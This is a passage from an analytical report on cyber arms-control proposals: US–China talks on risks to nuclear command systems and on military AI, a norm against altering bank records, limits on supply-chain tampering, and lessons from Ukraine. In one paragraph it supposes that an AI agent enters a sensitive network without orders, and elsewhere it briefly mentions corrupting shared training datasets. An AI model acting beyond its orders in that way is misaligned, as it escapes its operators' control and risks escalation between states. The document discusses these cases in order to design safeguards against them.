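Chinese officials generally believe the two countries must build trust before they can settle particular disputes, while American officials believe trust develops from settling disputes, often through restraint. Chinese officials see requests for details about capabilities before there is trust as another form of spying. The Americans wanted China to acknowledge its offensive cyber forces and explain how it would use them. China wanted the United States to acknowledge that it was stronger in cyberspace and that its strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

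The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial secrets showed that rivals can settle a specific problem despite distrusting each other. But an earlier cyber working group, set up in 2013, ended after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. Chinese participants worried that talks would benefit the stronger country more, since secrecy about China's forces helps offset American advantages. Some participants pointed out that secrecy might instead lead the stronger side to overreact in a conflict.

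Levite and colleagues partly avoid the dispute by proposing a sequence of steps. Each country would begin with internal reviews, exercises and briefings for its leaders, none of which requires trust in the other. Cautious official talks would follow. Mutual restraints would come last, and only if the talks went well and the wider relationship improved, which concedes a good deal to the Chinese view. The participants agreed that the two governments should quickly start talking about cyber risks to NC3, whatever their other differences.

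### Military AI and the official talks

Levite does not appear to have proposed a norm for military AI or to have joined a US–China dialogue on the subject. In the 2021 study, which comes closest, he and his colleagues suggest that the two governments acknowledge to each other that new capabilities, including AI, will cause concern about threats to NC3. They also cite the Soviet "Dead Hand," a system meant to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances, as an example of how protecting a deterrent can create new risks.

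Other experts have discussed military AI directly. According to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, American and Chinese participants in one dialogue agreed on questions that any negotiation should address, including which data and targets should be off limits and how to keep human commanders involved when AI-enabled weapons respond to an attack. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by an American and a Chinese author, proposes further steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

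The two governments reached their clearest agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of "grinding diplomacy" that preceded it. Ford's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) connects it with the fear that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The agreement resembles the 2021 proposal on who may order an attack and has the same weakness, because neither government can watch the other make the decision. It also does not cover AI that informs the decision.

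Official talks on AI itself have been less productive. Biden and Xi endorsed such talks in November 2023, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. China-US Focus reported that when the two sides met in Geneva the following year, the Chinese delegation pressed for looser American limits on technology exports. Singer (2026), writing for Carnegie, judged that the previous dialogues had failed but that a new one could turn out differently.

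At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to try again, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place within the countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

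The two governments gave the new dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue." "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference may be harmless, but Levite and Lyu proposed their glossary to prevent such confusion. A shared definition of "incident" matters more, because officials need to know when to send an alert. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

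Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. The only report of a new AI agreement there is *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, so it needs confirmation. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

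Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in China, and their agreements covered nuclear risks, among other subjects, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The three countries promised a dialogue on reducing those risks but made no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). That dialogue may suit the 2021 proposals better than AI talks that began among trade officials, because the proposals depend on the people who run nuclear and cyber forces. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on a military precedent, the US–China consultations on safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

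### Which proposals could apply to AI

Levite has not said which of the 2021 proposals would work for AI, so this paragraph is inference. The five levels of oversight would be the easiest to apply. A government could ask the same questions about an AI system before letting it operate near a rival's networks, without having to verify anything abroad. "Notify and withdraw" could also work. If an AI agent entered a sensitive network without orders, its owner could report the intrusion, perhaps through the new incident channel, and shut the agent down, provided the owner knew what it had done.

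The rule on who may order an attack would apply only partly to AI. A president can approve the use of an AI agent and set limits on it, but can't approve each step of an operation that runs faster than people can follow. The commitment on third parties would also weaken. Governments can pressure companies that run their own models, but the country where a model originated can't take it back once people have downloaded it. The ban on attacking satellites would apply whether or not an attacker used AI, but would not limit AI itself.

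The pledge on core NC3 could forbid intrusions run by AI as well as those by human hackers. It could not easily become a promise to keep AI out of a country's own warning and command systems, because violations would be harder to detect. The victim of a network intrusion has a chance of noticing it, but a country that secretly installed AI in its own NC3 would leave no trace in its rival's networks. The rival might have to hack into that NC3 to find out, which the original pledge would forbid.

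## Rules for financial data and supply chains, and lessons from cyber operations in Ukraine

Levite has also proposed limits on cyber operations against two largely civilian targets, bank records and the supply chain for digital products. Rivals run separate nuclear command networks, but they share a financial system and buy much of the same hardware and software, so an attack on either target could also hurt the attacker. Levite later studied the war in Ukraine to see how a major cyber power behaves while it is fighting.

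### A promise not to alter bank records

In *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) asked G20 leaders for two commitments. First, a state must not carry out or knowingly support an operation that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms." Second, it must respond promptly, as far as the law permits, when another state asks for help against such an operation that starts in its territory, passes through it or involves its citizens. Both commitments would apply in war and peace. Governments would also expect banks to follow existing security standards, so that banks don't neglect their defenses because states have promised not to attack.

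Suppose hackers working for state A break into a large bank in state B. A has kept its promise if they copy customers' statements to trace payments for missile parts, or flood the bank's website so that nobody can log in for a day. But A has broken it if they cut the balances of a few hundred accounts each night, for example from $50,000 to $5,000, or hide code in the bank's systems that could change balances later, even if nobody ever activates the code. If the hackers work through a server in state C, C must help B stop them when B asks.

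Slow changes to a bank's data may do more damage than a sudden shutdown, according to a 2017 MIT study quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability*. Large banks prepare for shutdowns, but small errors are hard to spot, and banks copy them into their backups. In one example, a bank whose data was changed every night for a month might have no recent backup it could trust. It would also have to work out which payments had relied on false balances, and financial law often treats completed payments as final.

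In the longer white paper, published in Spanish as *Hacia una norma internacional contra la manipulación de la integridad* (2017), Maurer, Levite and Perkovich explain why their proposed norm leaves out spying and most attempts to block access. Governments spy on banks to follow weapons proliferation, terrorism and money laundering. Neither custom nor international law forbids this. Few states would support a norm that did, and it would have little credibility. Blocked access is usually temporary, and there are technical defenses against it. Governments also block access when they impose sanctions. The white paper leaves open whether the norm should protect access to a few critical systems.

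A bank that finds an intruder may not know whether the intruder came to copy records or change them, and Maurer and colleagues ask whether anyone could develop techniques to tell the difference. In 2021, the same uncertainty led Levite and his co-authors to propose banning cyber spying in core NC3. Tolerating such spying in banks is reasonable because it does not make a government fear losing its missiles.

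### Why rivals might agree, and what the G20 did

Maurer and colleagues think rivals could accept this norm because the damage from false financial records would be hard to contain. An attack on a power grid mostly affects one country and its neighbors, but false records could bankrupt a bank and spread losses abroad, as the collapse of Lehman Brothers did in 2008. In 1914 Britain used its dominant position in world finance to wage economic war on Germany, but gave up within about three months under pressure from its allies and its own companies and workers. Governments have also mostly refrained from counterfeiting each other's money, though North Korea is an exception.

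The major powers have shown some interest in sparing the financial system. The United States reportedly chose not to attack Saddam Hussein's financial networks. Russia's 2011 draft convention on information security would have protected international flows of financial data from interference, and China persuaded the International Monetary Fund to include its currency in the fund's reserve basket. Maurer and colleagues found no public evidence of states manipulating financial data in the incidents they reviewed up to 2016. The main exception was an attack, allegedly by North Korea, that wiped hard drives at South Korean financial institutions.

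This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state that altered financial data skillfully would leave little for the public to find. States also give up little by promising not to do what none of them wants to do. Richard Clarke, a former White House official who had proposed a broader ban with Robert Knake in 2010, did not consider that a defect. A 2013 report by his company, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, observes that arms control often begins with such promises. An explicit promise would at least give states a common basis for acting against anyone who broke it.

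The promise would go beyond settled law in wartime. Legal experts disagree about whether the law of war protects data, and the United States counts facilities that sustain an enemy's war effort as possible military targets. A state might therefore be allowed to bomb a bank but not to tamper with its records. Maurer and colleagues list this mismatch among their open questions. They include wartime partly because countries will need money to rebuild.

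Nine days before the white paper appeared, the G20's finance ministers warned that malicious use of digital technology could endanger financial stability. They asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to survey existing rules. This put more pressure on banks and regulators but placed no limits on governments' own hackers. Maurer and Nyikos, in *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, urged the G20's leaders to adopt the pledge at their July 2017 summit and to set up a working group. Searches found no record of the leaders adopting the pledge. According to a later Carnegie Endowment strategy for the financial sector, it was still unclear who was responsible for protecting the system from cyber attacks.

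### Tampering with digital products

A bank's records are only as safe as the products that store them. In *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, Levite (2019) proposed rules against tampering with such products at any stage, from design to the updates that customers install years later. In 2017 attackers hijacked the update mechanism of a Ukrainian accounting program that many multinational companies used. They distributed malware called NotPetya, which spread around the world and did up to $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate.

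Levite would allow governments to tamper with products through "discrete" interventions, such as an implant in one piece of industrial software on its way to a particular target. He would rule out "systemic" interventions, which affect every copy of a product or a whole production line. The distinction is less clear when a company makes a product for only a few customers, or a production run for a single country.

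Discrete interventions would still need safeguards. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, spread by mistake to tens of thousands of computers. It did not damage them, because it acted only on particular Siemens controllers set up like those in the Iranian facilities. Its makers had also programmed it to stop copying itself after June 24, 2012. Levite wants senior officials to approve each intervention, weigh its economic as well as security risks, and have a plan for limiting the harm if someone exposes it. He would apply stricter criteria to operations that change how a system works than to those that only collect information. Governments should also let companies keep supporting products they have already sold.

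Companies would promise not to create systemic weaknesses, or help anyone else create them, for any purpose. They would secure their update and remote-access features, fix flaws quickly and notify affected customers. They would also warn foreign customers if the companies' home government gave orders that conflicted with the customers' local laws. In return, governments could expect companies to answer lawful requests for information the companies already held.

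This exchange came from Levite's interviews. He had planned to write only about governments, but officials told him that restraint would be easier if companies helped them meet legitimate security needs. Companies' legal and security officers wanted rewards for firms that complied and penalties for firms that did not.

Levite concedes that nobody can detect every sophisticated intervention or always distinguish a deliberate flaw from a mistake. He thinks rules can still deter if a government can't safely assume it will escape detection. Companies would record the origin of every important component, so investigators could trace a flaw to its source. If investigators found a tampered device, they could check others of the same model to see whether the intervention was systemic. An independent panel of experts would examine disputed cases and judge whether a flaw was plausibly more than an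 innocent error. Governments could deny contracts to companies that refused to accept these obligations.

The panel would have limited power because it could not publish a report without the inspected company's consent. Its inspections would cover products, but governments' procedures for approving interventions would remain largely secret.

Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to resist these rules. A compromised product can give them large amounts of information without a spy in the country, and they can also use it to sabotage a weapons program or get into an enemy's infrastructure. Such access takes a long time to arrange, so agencies want it in place before they know whether they will need it. Levite answers that digital products already contain so many accidental flaws that governments have little need to add more. His argument is persuasive for ordinary investigations, but less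 so for a well-defended military target whose flaws an agency has not found.

He also points out that only a few governments can tamper systemically, so a few commitments could change a great deal. Those governments would also give up the most. When he wrote, neither the United States nor China had joined the Paris Call, a broad declaration on security in cyberspace that every member of the European Union had endorsed. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I* describes the UN's supply-chain norm as including national frameworks for managing supplier risk and good practices for vendors. Levite's distinction is more demanding for governments because it concerns their own deliberate tampering.

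Levite suggested extending the rules to data and algorithms, including training data for machine-learning systems. Under his distinction, corrupting a dataset that many developers share would presumably count as systemic. In 2024 he wrote about dependence on cloud services after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The fault was accidental, but it spread through the kind of update channel that he asked companies to secure in his 2019 paper.

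### Cyber operations in a shooting war

Levite assessed the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in the Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (2023). He relied on press reports, a Microsoft study and the work of Carnegie colleagues, particularly Jon Bateman. He calls his conclusions hypotheses because the public evidence was poor and he did not know what Russia had expected its hackers to achieve. They also might not apply to other wars, which could lack Russia's unusual approach to cyber operations, the same scale of foreign help or defenders as experienced as Ukraine's.

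His main conclusion is that cyber operations can be prominent before a war but become secondary once fighting begins. They can't occupy territory, their effects often wear off, and commanders find them harder to predict than missile strikes. Bateman found that Russia's most prominent cyber attacks came very early in the war. One disabled equipment of the satellite company Viasat and had effects beyond Ukraine. This timing fits the incentive to strike early that Levite and Lyu had described for the United States and China, because a defender's changes can ruin an attack that took months to prepare.

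Bateman offered several reasons why the attacks then faded. The original war plan had collapsed, Russia may not have prepared further attacks, and sophisticated attacks take time to replace. Levite added that Russia may have kept some tools in reserve, partly to deter Western governments from intervening. He lacked the inside information to say which explanation was right.

Microsoft claimed that Russia frequently coordinated its hacking with its military operations, but Bateman found little evidence of this apart from the Viasat attack. Levite thinks any military would find such coordination difficult. Planners have to fit a cyber attack to a particular time and place, and they can't easily change it when the battle changes. They also have to tell more people about it, which makes a leak more likely.

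Ukraine's cell towers and data servers kept working through missile and cyber attacks, with temporary setbacks. Ukraine had years of practice, early warning of the invasion, and help from Western governments and companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Levite credits AI, cyber tools and the merging of data from many sensors with improving the picture of the battlefield. Ukraine and its allies gained more from this than Russia did, but they still could not predict the outcome of the fighting.

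Russia may judge its cyber performance more favorably than Western analysts do. Levite reports that it relies mostly on electronic warfare units, which jam and locate radio signals, for battlefield support. Its hackers mainly gather intelligence and try to intimidate people and control what they hear. Russia also tolerates damage that the United States tries to avoid. Both countries carried out sophisticated peacetime attacks, Russia on part of Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and the United States on Iran's centrifuges, but only the United States took great care to limit the wider harm.

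Other assessments support the view that cyber operations played a secondary role in the war, but explain it differently. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found more cyber attacks during the war but no all-out cyberwar. It attributes this to Ukrainian determination, the nature of cyber operations and a Russian preference for misinformation. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Pentagon testimony that wartime cyber operations work best as a complement to conventional ones. The Pentagon attributed their limited role in Ukraine to the difficulty of combining different kinds of operation and to Ukraine's resilience, and did not conclude that Russia's cyber arsenal was weak. CNA (2023) found no clear consensus among experts on how to interpret the evidence. None of these assessments is later than May 2024, so they cannot show whether Russia has since improved at combining cyber and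 conventional attacks.

### Restraint after Ukraine

The financial and supply-chain proposals both protect something narrower than "critical infrastructure," a term that states define differently. Both rely on rivals depending on the same systems, and both assign duties to companies as well as governments.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is discouraging for broader promises to limit cyber attacks. Its forces repeatedly attacked power, heating and water plants, hospitals and schools with both conventional weapons and cyber operations. In his Carnegie paper, Levite draws the "sobering conclusion" that a state willing to hit such places with missiles is unlikely to spare them from hacking, especially since most people consider hacking less destructive. Ukraine has relied on irregular forces too, including a volunteer "IT Army" that takes its targets from a state body and has attacked what Russia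 would consider civilian infrastructure. Levite expects controls to loosen in any long war, as leaders delegate authority and widen the list of targets, and he doubts that a ceasefire would stop the hacking.

The war provides less evidence about the narrower promise on bank records. Levite's paper describes no case of hackers altering them, but Russia may have lacked the ability or the interest, or may have concealed what it did. In 2022 Western governments cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. The proposed norm permits such sanctions, but they weaken one reason for restraint by leaving Russia with less to lose if the financial system fails. Maurer and colleagues had never expected states detached from the world economy to comply. China is much more closely tied to that economy, so the argument that dependence encourages restraint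 remains stronger for China.

Several large technology companies openly helped Ukraine, which creates a difficulty for the supply-chain principles. Their support helped Ukraine survive, but Beijing or Moscow could now doubt that an American supplier would treat all its customers alike in a crisis. Levite questions whether companies that must make a profit could keep up such support, or would offer it in another war.

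Enforcement may be an even greater problem, since both proposals depend on other states to penalize violators. According to Levite, Russia had faced no severe consequences for eight years of indiscriminate cyber operations against Ukraine before 2022. He warns that other governments may conclude they could do the same.
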